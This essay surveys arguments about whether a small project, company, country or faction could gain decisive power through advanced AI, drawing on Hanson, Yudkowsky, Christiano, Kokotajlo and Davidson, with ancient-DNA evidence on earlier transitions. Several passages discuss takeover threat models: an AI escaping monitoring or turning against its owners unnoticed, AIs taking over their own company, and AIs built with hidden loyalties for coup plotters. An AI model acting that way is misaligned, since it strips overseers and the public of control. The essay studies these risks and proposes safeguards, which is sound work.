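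A project that starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity must double its capacity about 20 times to match the world's, even if the rest of the world stands still. To do this in four weeks, it would have to double every 34 hours. The world economy takes about 15 years to double. Better software may well help people write better software, but Hanson pointed out that this helps people outside the project nearly as much as people inside it. The project therefore needs some large advantage that others don't have.

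Hanson doubted that a small project could suddenly become a much better innovator in general. He thinks intelligence is just an average of how well a system does many different mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. The project would therefore have to improve thousands of modules, which he thought was far too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

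He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to what somebody in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that industry is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and waves it about in the town square to make people bow down. In fact, industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in many places.

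Deep learning has weakened this argument. The same training methods have made AI systems better at translation, programming and mathematics, so it now seems possible to improve many abilities largely by improving one set of methods. But these methods need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which small projects lack. Hanson's conclusion about small projects has therefore held up better than his reason for it. He also wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks far too slow.

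A commenter objected that large changes often come from seeing a problem differently, not from thousands of improvements. The examples were Ignaz Semmelweis, who sharply reduced deaths in a maternity ward by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who reorganised shipping around the standard container. These simple ideas mattered a great deal, but other hospitals and shipping companies eventually adopted them, and neither man came to control medicine or trade, so both cases fit Hanson's prediction quite well.

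Hanson allowed one exception. A brain emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last step to a working one could bring a sudden gain. People would be moving existing intelligence onto machines rather than inventing it piece by piece. This is a substantial concession, since he had long expected emulations to come first, but a sudden gain would not necessarily go to a single project.

### Secrecy, replacement and exceptions

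One of Hanson's first readers argued that AI would be easier to hide than farming or industry. Rivals could usually figure out a new farming or industrial method, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, and could even put it in robots with tamper-proof hardware. Hanson came closest to answering this in the 2014 post, where he agreed that a project could isolate itself to protect its gains, but said that it would then lose the revenue it needed to grow.

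That is only a partial answer, because AI companies can earn money by letting customers use an AI over the internet while keeping the program to themselves, and a project with a rich backer may not need revenue at all. A better reply is that secrets rarely last. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare.

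A reader on the EA Forum replied that lumpy advances and broad improvements probably go together, because an AI that can improve itself would also progress quickly. This would make Hanson's three conditions more likely to occur together. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. If a broad improvement always came with a lumpy advance, it would be one in a hundred.

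The same early reader also pointed out that farming did not put people out of work, and that workers who lost their jobs to industry could find new ones, whereas AI might take over most of the economy. Another commenter predicted that vastly superior technology would soon wipe out unmodified humans. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias comments that past transitions gave little reason to expect the kind of inequality in which some are "wiped out". The commenter answered that AI, unlike farming, could replace human brains, so it would compete with humans and not just with other ideas.

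Hanson gave a fuller answer in *AI risk again*, a blog post from March 2023. Leaders of companies and governments already take benefits, which Hanson calls rents, at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. He thinks competition keeps these rents tolerable. He argued that even if AIs took two or four times as much, people could still have a rich and growing future. Suppose rents rose from 5% of output to 20%. Owners would keep 80% instead of 95%, and an economy that doubled every three months would make up the difference in about three weeks.

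This reply assumes that people own the businesses that AIs run and that each business is a small part of the economy, so it holds only if nobody has already taken over. It also does little for people who own nothing and can no longer earn a wage.

Hanson expected some readers to call AI an exception to the historical pattern, and reminded them that people had once said the old rules didn't apply to dot-com companies. One commenter replied that anyone can "half-prove anything" by throwing away enough information. Another compared predicting AI from farming and industry to predicting the properties of neutron stars from gold and lead, and thought the relevant precedents were cases in which a new kind of replicator displaced an old one. Hanson answered that people should add any missing cases to the data and use statistics to decide which ones to ignore. That is good advice in general, but four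 or five cases are too few for statistics to help much.

He defended the comparison itself with the example of a hammer. Someone carrying it cares about its weight and size, while someone hanging it on a wall cares about its texture and colour. In the same way, AI could be very different from farming but still resemble it in the features that affect growth. Yudkowsky replied that putting human brains, farming, industry and AI into one category comes close to assuming the conclusion. He said we can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either from the fact that it has killed other people or from knowing what it does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would be much help if Socrates had a very different body.

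Hanson attributes the narrowing of the gaps to information sharing and interdependence. Whether AI is exceptional in general therefore matters less than whether rivals can still copy the leader and whether the leader still needs them.

### What would change Hanson's mind

In his 2023 post, Hanson expects a slower transition than he forecast in 2008. He now thinks it will take about a decade, not a few years at most as he had earlier said, and expects it some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards, the economy might double every few months or faster. He argues that a decade would give people plenty of time to notice dangerous behaviour in ordinary testing.

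Hanson also sets out what a takeover by one small project would require. The project must find a single extremely powerful innovation and keep others from using it. Its AI must become better than people at almost everything important, manage its own enormous size, and have plans and goals of its own. For the outcome to be a disaster, the AI's behaviour must also turn sharply against its owners' wishes without their noticing in time. Hanson accepts that this could happen, but thinks it is very far from anything in our experience.

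Hanson granted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from one innovation, but said that large parts of the world grew together each time. This is a fair description of farming and industry, but it is harder to accept for the human revolution, since he had written in 2008 that humans displaced chimpanzees.

In a later debate, Hanson estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at below 1% by multiplying the probabilities of several assumptions. If seven assumptions each have a 50% chance, the product is 0.8%. But the assumptions are not independent, because an AI that improves enormously in a few days would also be more likely to escape monitoring. If the first two each have a 50% chance, and each of the other five has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 15%. We therefore can't infer much from the number of assumptions without knowing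 how closely they are connected.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson said that AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. He said that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper, and that most innovation consists of many little things. He said his view could be changed by a series of unusually large advances in AI, or by evidence that a single innovation in brain architecture separates humans from other primates, because AI developers might then find something similar.

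In the same interview, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the boom of the time looked much like earlier ones. Progress since then makes that forecast look far too slow, but he could still be right about who would gain. In his 2023 post, he also wrote that chatbots were very unlike the self-improving agents people feared, and that even a much better chatbot would need great skill at designing and testing new AI systems before it could try to improve itself rapidly. AI companies have since built agents that do some of this work, so the difference is now smaller.

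Hanson also watches how many jobs machines take, and expects that number to change a lot before AI becomes dangerous. Such a change would be a useful warning if AI spread gradually through the economy. But if Yudkowsky is right about the timing, employment figures could look normal right up to a takeover.

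## The case that a large company, a state or a bloc would win

Under Christiano's main forecast, a small project is unlikely to take over, but he thinks a major power could pull far enough ahead to defeat everyone else. Several later writers hold versions of this middle position. They expect, as Hanson does, that progress will be continuous and need enormous resources, but they agree with Yudkowsky that one competitor might still end up in control.

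### Gradual progress and large actors

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm, and expects the acceleration. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output would then grow by about 19% a year for those four years, which is extremely fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's older categories, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would probably count as moderate.

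He expects AI that raises growth to about 50% a year to arrive some years before AI that raises it to 100%. In those years, large companies would already be selling the weaker AI and using it in their own research, and armies would have weapons it had helped design. A basement project would have to overtake all of them with far less money and hardware.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that a forerunner can have most of the technology and little of the effect. He adds that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Christiano accepts that there are exceptions and considers nuclear weapons the biggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

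### A lead of months in a faster industrial revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted the gradual picture for the sake of argument and tried to show that one project could still win. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave at least a 30% chance that such a future would include a single AI project, or a single AI, able to take over the world. He worried about an AI that escaped its makers' control. He did not expect people to use the ability for conquest, and thought a project with a well-behaved AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on rival projects.

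To estimate how long a lead would have to be, he borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910. If so, a country with a thirty-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world. If technology advances ten times as fast, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and at a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months should.

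Kokotajlo thought that leads of this length were fairly common in technology and that an AI project could keep one. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 or 100 times, because the people involved would still be human and would work in the same kinds of companies and governments. The pressure to make money would not speed up that much either. DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

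He also answered Hanson's question of how one project could innovate faster than everyone else put together. In his model, each project can use every public innovation as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations therefore has the most innovations to use, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

In the scenario he sketched, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He wrote that six months would then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial revolution. But at Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead corresponds to thirty years only if the speed-up is at least 60 times, so his scenario works only in the upper part of that range.

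Christiano replied in the comments that hoarding inventions would be too expensive. A company sells the use of its inventions and spends the money on inventing more, so a project that refuses to sell will soon have fewer inventions than competitors that do. He added that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and that "coalition of states" would be a better name for it than "project".

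Kokotajlo came to find this persuasive. In a booming economy, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be much poorer than the next year's investors. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole AI-driven economy and spending the money on one secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as everyone else's output. The argument therefore holds only for an actor with the power to tax.

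### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were a lead measured in calendar time. Many commenters had disputed that a leader could keep its lead, but as far as he knew none had noticed this problem.

Kokotajlo explained this with two identical cars that accelerate down a ramp onto a highway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while the *follower's lag*, the calendar time a rival needs to match what the leader could already do, stays the same. But most of the ideas the leader uses will probably be public. Kokotajlo compared these public ideas to a strong wind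 behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the leader's acceleration, the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in seconds.

Suppose the leader knows 30 ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival learns ten ideas a year, so it is three years behind. Then research everywhere speeds up tenfold. Each year the leader now learns 90 public ideas and finds ten more that it keeps secret, while the rival learns only the public ones. After three years the leader is 60 ideas ahead, twice as many as before, but the rival can now learn that many in eight months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

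A commenter asked whether the ability to take over depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and said that a model built on ideas would probably be better than his own. In the example, thirty years of progress at the old pace is 300 ideas, so the leader needs another 270 secret ideas. At ten a year, that takes 27 years. If the leader made 30% of all discoveries instead of 10%, it would take nine years, and if research were also a hundred times as fast as before instead of ten times, about eleven months. These figures assume that nothing leaks. The result depends heavily on how much of the world's research happens inside one organisation.

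Kokotajlo reached a similar view without the arithmetic. He thought a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. He still believed a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive if a project could keep it, and that leads of that length were reasonably common. He was also comfortable predicting that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in past accelerations, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as the technology.

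By then Kokotajlo and Christiano held fairly similar views. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might gain enough of a technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that he pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery, and had never pictured it fighting a war against that government. Usually, in his picture, AIs that the company had built or bought would have taken over the company first.

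### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor might also win without fighting. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies advanced AI's effects on society, asks whether the leading country could grow until everyone else's economy was tiny next to its own. He calls the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

Under exponential growth, a large economy can't increase its relative lead as long as everyone grows at the same rate. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both double every thirty years, that ratio will never change. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, because countries can then turn output into more workers, who produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up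 growth very much.

He uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the output that an economy starts with, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for everyone. It describes an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. Suppose a country starts with 25 units of output and a trading bloc made up of everyone else starts with 75.

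| Growth of the bloc so far | Output of the bloc | Output of the country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 3 to 1 |
| Doubled | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 |
| Tenfold | 750 | 35.7 | 21 to 1 |
| Hundredfold | 7,500 | 37.3 | 201 to 1 |

The country's output keeps growing but does not exceed 37.5 units by the time the equation makes the bloc's output infinite. No real economy can become infinitely large, so the inequality between them depends on how much each grows before reaching physical limits.

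The outcome also depends on how unequal the competitors are at the start. If the leader has 51 units and everyone else has 49, the leader's share is only about 58% after the leader has grown tenfold. To reach 99%, the leader would have to grow about 2,400-fold. A bare majority is enough to dominate in principle, but only after a very long period of accelerating growth.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

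The example of 25 against 75 comes from the first objection Davidson considers. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total above half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise a country's own share past half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is more than the whole world's output, so this works only if the eightfold rise is in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from one-third to eight-thirds.) The United States and its allies already have more than half.

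No country makes everything it needs, however. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson answers that a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half if the break cut every country's output to a third. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. And if the economy doubles every few weeks, losing a few weeks of growth is a small sacrifice for dominance.

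This answer assumes that a break hurts everyone equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only a quarter of theirs. The leader is left with 20% of the original world output and the others with 30%, so they would outgrow it. The leader would have to make sure that a break hurt it no more than it hurt the others.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and then China to grow faster than the United States for decades. A leading country that wanted to prevent copying would have to keep out spies and hackers, restrict access to its AIs, and stop rivals from getting even one robot to take apart. It would also have to forbid its companies from making many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Many of its citizens would object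 to shutting out other democracies.

Copying might be hard to prevent even without theft. AIs can do mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, and combining them with American AIs would be very profitable. Davidson imagines American AIs telling German workers how to use German machines to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Whoever keeps the profit, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there.

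The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks two replies are especially strong. The bloc's members might share an ideology, with no smaller group among them having a separate one to unite it against the rest. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

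He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether any country would try. He thinks the most likely candidate is the United States and its allies, who could extend their current export controls on AI chips so as to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same if China led in AI.

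The leader could then try to make its advantage permanent by taking most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. Otherwise, other countries would catch up when technology reached its limits and growth had to slow. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that held most of the resources in space would stay ahead. Davidson is less sure that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would have strong reason to resist.

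Even an enormous economy might not give its owner control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but that the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target, so a leading country could hardly be certain of destroying every weapon. Until it could be certain, outgrowing the rest of the world would produce extreme inequality between countries but not a takeover.

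### One company or a small country

In an appendix, Davidson finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before its rivals do, and then buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging those rivals. It would then need to gain more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before anyone caught up.

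The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If its machines can build copies of themselves every month, it will have $512 trillion by the end. Davidson thinks machines are unlikely to double that quickly at first. He estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after AI matches people. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

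Davidson later decided that this was the wrong moment to start counting. The company might first go through a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better algorithms alone accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, and its AIs might then design much faster machines. After an exchange with Kokotajlo in the comments, he thought the most plausible case involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and kept falling. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would end up with only $16 trillion, or 4% of what everyone else has, so it would have to fall steeply for the company to overtake them. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail to do so, but he was less confident than before.

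Kokotajlo argued in the same exchange that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and other countries could not attack it or cut off its trade. Rivals would copy at human speed, he said, so copying would hardly matter to a leader moving a hundred times as fast. Their engineers might take months to understand a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Once AIs did all the research, no people would know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit.

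Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up inventing but not copying, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo was imagining rival engineers without comparable AI, while Davidson expected other countries to have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or to rent the leader's. But Davidson granted that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might give the leader a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and copying might then be too slow for rivals to catch up.

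Kokotajlo gave the example of Israel being six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power. He then withdrew it, because the United States has more than ten times as much and would soon catch up. The example worked only when he assumed that the Americans would need another six months whatever they did. He called this setup unlikely, and it is. Even in his hypothetical case, a small country needed a lead that a larger rival could not close with more computing power.

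They also disagreed about established companies. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse to deal with the leader on poor terms, wait six months and work with whoever came second. Kokotajlo replied that the leader's AIs could steal ASML's data, buy the company or offer its suppliers more money. Davidson doubted that the theft would work, since such companies keep their most valuable knowledge offline and in people's heads, and he thought rebuilding ASML's machines would take months even with the suppliers' help. He thought a stronger argument was that the leader might sabotage everyone else's AI research for years, so that ASML would gain nothing by waiting. The leader would then be relying on force as well as growth.

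### A few people inside a large actor

Davidson suggested that a country might make the effort needed to prevent copying if a small group had already seized control of it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make such a seizure possible. According to its summary, the people most likely to try are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could succeed even in established democracies.

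Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. AIs that could do these jobs would remove that protection, and the report describes three ways a few people could then gain control. Institutional leaders might openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone might secretly build a hard-to-detect loyalty into AIs, so that an army or ministry using them would unknowingly be working for that person. Or a few senior people might have sole access to AIs that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

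In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Davidson distinguishes three routes to power. In a military coup, the plotters turn existing armed forces against the government. In what he calls self-built hard power, a private group makes its own AI-controlled army. In autocratisation, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power.

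Building an army takes factories and a long time without interference, so a private group that tried would face much the same difficulties as Davidson's company. A head of state who uses AI to get rid of checks and balances already has an army and a treasury. Plotters who took over a state's armed forces using AIs secretly loyal to them would not have to pay for those forces either. So it may be much easier for a few people to capture a large actor than to build one.

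Such a group could be as small as the team Yudkowsky once imagined, or even a single person. But it would have the resources of a large company or government, so objections about the cost of computing don't apply to it. The main obstacle is other people in the same organisation, who might notice the plan or have equally good AIs of their own.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards meant to preserve this obstacle. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AIs with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing the best AIs would also make secrets harder to keep, so a country trying to outgrow the world would be tempted to limit its best AI to a very few people, which is one of the conditions that make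 a coup easier.

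## Who gained from earlier changes in the growth rate

Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality depends on his claim that the pioneers of each new growth mode gained less than those of the one before. His evidence, in *History of Transition Inequality*, was a few rough figures for four transitions.

The oldest change was the origin of multicellular life. Hanson thought that one lineage, probably a tiny one, soon came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, if not its mass. The next change was the human brain. He didn't know how many individuals first had whatever made it special, but our ancestors have since gone through a few bottlenecks, in which at most a few thousand people were the ancestors of almost everyone alive now. Later waves of migrants out of Africa also seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones.

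Farming gave its pioneers a smaller advantage. Hanson estimated that invading farmers supplied 20 to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that the rest came from locals who learned the invaders' techniques fast enough to survive. For industry, he put Western Europe's share of world population at about 18% in 1500 and about 4% today. Many descendants of the Western Europeans of 1500 live elsewhere, but he thought it unlikely that they make up more than half of today's people. He concluded that those Europeans had gained less than a factor of 2.5.

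Hanson's own inputs give a slightly higher limit of 2.8 (50% divided by 18%). The 18% may also be wrong. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose output data Hanson used in his IEEE Spectrum article, estimated that Western Europe had about 13% of world population and about 18% of world output in 1500, so Hanson may have used the output share instead of the population share. Starting from 13%, the limit is 3.8, which is still far smaller than the gains he describes for the two oldest cases.

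### What "descended from" means

Counting descendants can be misleading when groups mix. Suppose a town starts with equal numbers of settlers and locals, who marry at random and have equally large families. Three-quarters of their children have at least one settler parent, and fifteen-sixteenths of their grandchildren have at least one settler grandparent. The settlers' share nearly doubles in two generations by that count, even though they still account for half of the town's ancestry.

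Hanson's limit could therefore be much too low or much too high, depending on how descent is measured. A person alive today has about a million places in their family tree twenty generations back, around 1500, and counts as a descendant if just one of them is filled by a Western European. If everybody had one, the Western Europeans of 1500 would have gone from 18% of the world's people to being ancestors of 100%, a factor of 5.6. Measured by share of ancestry, the factor is much smaller, and they may well have gained nothing. Western Europe now has 4% of the world's people, so for the Europeans of 1500 just to have kept their 18%, people elsewhere would need to have, in total, three and a half times as much of their ancestry as Western Europe's residents do.

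Europeans began settling the Americas more than two centuries before anybody built a useful steam engine, so industry can't account for all of their descendants there.

### Older lineages have had longer to spread

Hanson's measure also exaggerates the gains from old transitions. In every generation some people leave no children, often through bad luck. Given enough time, everyone alive will descend from a small number of ancestors, even if those ancestors had no advantage. Hanson mentions this effect at the start of his post but doesn't correct for it.

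A standard result in population genetics suggests how large the effect is. In a population that stays at *N* people, all the copies of a typical gene trace back to a single copy about 4*N* generations ago. Hanson's figure for the first protohumans is 10,000, so at 25 years per generation this would take a million years. The foraging era lasted about twice that long, while industry is only about 200 years old, or eight generations. Even if every group of pioneers had gained the same advantage, the older groups would look more successful today.

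A bottleneck doesn't show that the survivors had better brains, either, since a drought or an epidemic could have killed everyone else. It also isn't clear that multicellular life came to dominate. A biologist who commented on Overcoming Bias pointed out that bacteria are far more diverse than animals or plants, and doubted Hanson's figures for the growth of animal brains. Another reader wrote that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that people find interesting. This leaves farming and industry as the only two cases in which the figures are very informative.

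### Ancient DNA and the first farmers

Hanson wrote before geneticists could read DNA from large numbers of prehistoric skeletons. They can now estimate how much of the farmers' ancestry was local by comparing their DNA with that of the foragers who lived in the same place before them. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual change in ancestry in Europe at 70 to 100%, above Hanson's entire range of 20 to 50%. Farmers whose ancestors came from western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, spread across the continent between 6500 and 4000 BCE and supplied most or all of the later ancestry.

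British foragers contributed almost no ancestry to Britain's early farmers. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) studied 6 British foragers and 67 early British farmers. About 74% of the farmers' ancestry came from the Aegean region, and much of the rest came from foragers on the continent, with whom the farmers' ancestors had mixed before reaching Britain. British farmers had only about 10% more forager ancestry than early farmers in Spain and Portugal, and some of that probably also came from the continent. The researchers found clear signs of recent mixing within Britain only in western Scotland.

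Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, found much the same there. The ancestry of Danish foragers stayed nearly constant for about 4,500 years. Then, around 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. Local foragers supplied less than about 10% of the later farmers' ancestry, and only some of the farmers had any. One man from this period had a forager's ancestry but ate like a farmer and was buried with farmers' grave goods, so at least a few locals adopted the farmers' way of life.

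Hanson's explanation that locals survived because they learned quickly enough doesn't fit Denmark very well. Farming reached Denmark a thousand years after it reached central Europe. In the meantime, Danish foragers seem to have traded for axes with farmers south of the Baltic, so they probably knew about farming. They had forty generations to copy it, but the incoming farmers still replaced them.

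Foragers did better in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, where people kept about 50% forager ancestry for three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. Olalde and colleagues report that all 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men they could check had male lines typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 female lines came from farmers. Forager communities had apparently taken in farming women, who may have brought farming techniques with them. The researchers suggest that the wetlands did not suit early farming, so the locals may have survived as much because of the land as because they were good at copying farmers.

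Further east, some populations hardly changed. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* describes 4,000 years of genetic continuity around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* found that incoming farmers contributed little or no ancestry in the Baltic, but mixed repeatedly with foragers along the lower Danube. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that the two groups mixed over three thousand years, and that some foragers were still unmixed in 4300 BCE. Hanson's 20 to 50% is a fair guess for places like the lower Rhine, but too low for most of Europe. His figures for Africa and Bali may still be right, because these studies cover only Europe.

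Farmers could have replaced foragers on this scale without mass killing. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, simulated the spread of farming into central Europe and compared the results with DNA from 67 people. They estimated that farmers had about five times the foragers' effective population, which is roughly the number of people who pass on their genes. They also inferred that the two groups competed only to a limited extent, and that mixing started low and increased over many generations. If a population starts with five farmers for every forager, and they mix and have equally large families, farmers will supply 83% of later ancestry without anyone being killed. Most of the farmers' advantage may have come from farming's ability to feed more people from the same land.

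### Pioneers who were replaced in turn

The first farmers often didn't keep what they had gained. In Denmark they lasted only about a thousand years, or fewer than 50 generations. Then people arrived whose ancestry came largely from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and the Danish farmers contributed only 3 to 18% of later ancestry. In Britain, newcomers who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90 to 100% of the farmers' ancestry from about 2500 BCE. The DNA alone doesn't explain how this happened, and *The return of the Beaker Folk* (Armit and Reich, 2021) proposes two hypotheses, Beaker Colonisation and Steppe Drift.

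Farmers also replaced other farmers. At a tomb in the Paris Basin, people from southern France and Iberia had largely replaced the builders' descendants by about 2900 BCE, according to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*.

How much the pioneers gained therefore depends on when we measure it. The people who had brought farming to Britain held almost the whole island in 3000 BCE, but a thousand years later their descendants there held almost none of it. The people who replaced them also farmed, so starting first gave no lasting protection against others with the same technology.

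### Whether the trend survives

Hanson's figures for farming and industry are hard to compare because the farming figure is a share of ancestry in the places that farmers reached, while the industrial figure is the growth in a group's share of the whole world. We can convert the farming figure to growth if we assume that the farmers entering Europe made up 5% of the combined population at first. If they supplied 35% of later ancestry, the middle of Hanson's range, their share grew by a factor of seven. If they supplied 85%, the middle of the newer range, it grew by a factor of 17.

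So the gap between farming and industry is probably larger than Hanson thought, which supports his argument. But the gap between farming and the human expansion before it has nearly disappeared. Neanderthals contributed about 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa today. Danish foragers contributed less than 10% of later ancestry in Denmark, and British foragers perhaps no more than that in Britain. In much of Europe, farmers seem to have replaced foragers almost as completely as earlier humans replaced Neanderthals.

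The pioneers' gain in descendants therefore fell, but most of the fall came with industry. That transition may have started a new pattern or been an exception, and we can't tell which from one case. The record supports a fall much better than it supports a steady decline that we could extend to the next transition.

### Industry in income and power

Western Europeans gained far more in output than in number of descendants. By Maddison's estimates, Britain produced about 1.1% of world output in 1500, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870, when it had about 2.5% of the world's people. China and India together produced about half of world output in 1820 but less than a tenth in 1950, when they still had more than a third of the world's people.

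The gap in average income also widened. In 1820, after ten thousand years of farming, people in the richest region of the world had about three times the income of people in the poorest. By 1998 they had 19 times as much. Estimates for 1820 are rough, but no plausible error would account for an increase that large.

Political control became even more unequal. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. Just before the First World War, Britain alone ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people.

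| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe's share of world population | 18% (1500) | 4% (2008) | 0.2 times |
| Share of people descended from Western Europeans of 1500 | 18% (1500) | at most 50% (2008) | at most 2.8 times |
| Land that Europeans controlled | 35% (1800) | 84% (1914) | 2.4 times |
| Income of the richest region relative to the poorest | 3 to 1 (1820) | 19 to 1 (1998) | 6 times |
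| Britain's share of world output | 1.1% (1500) | 9% (1870) | 8 times |

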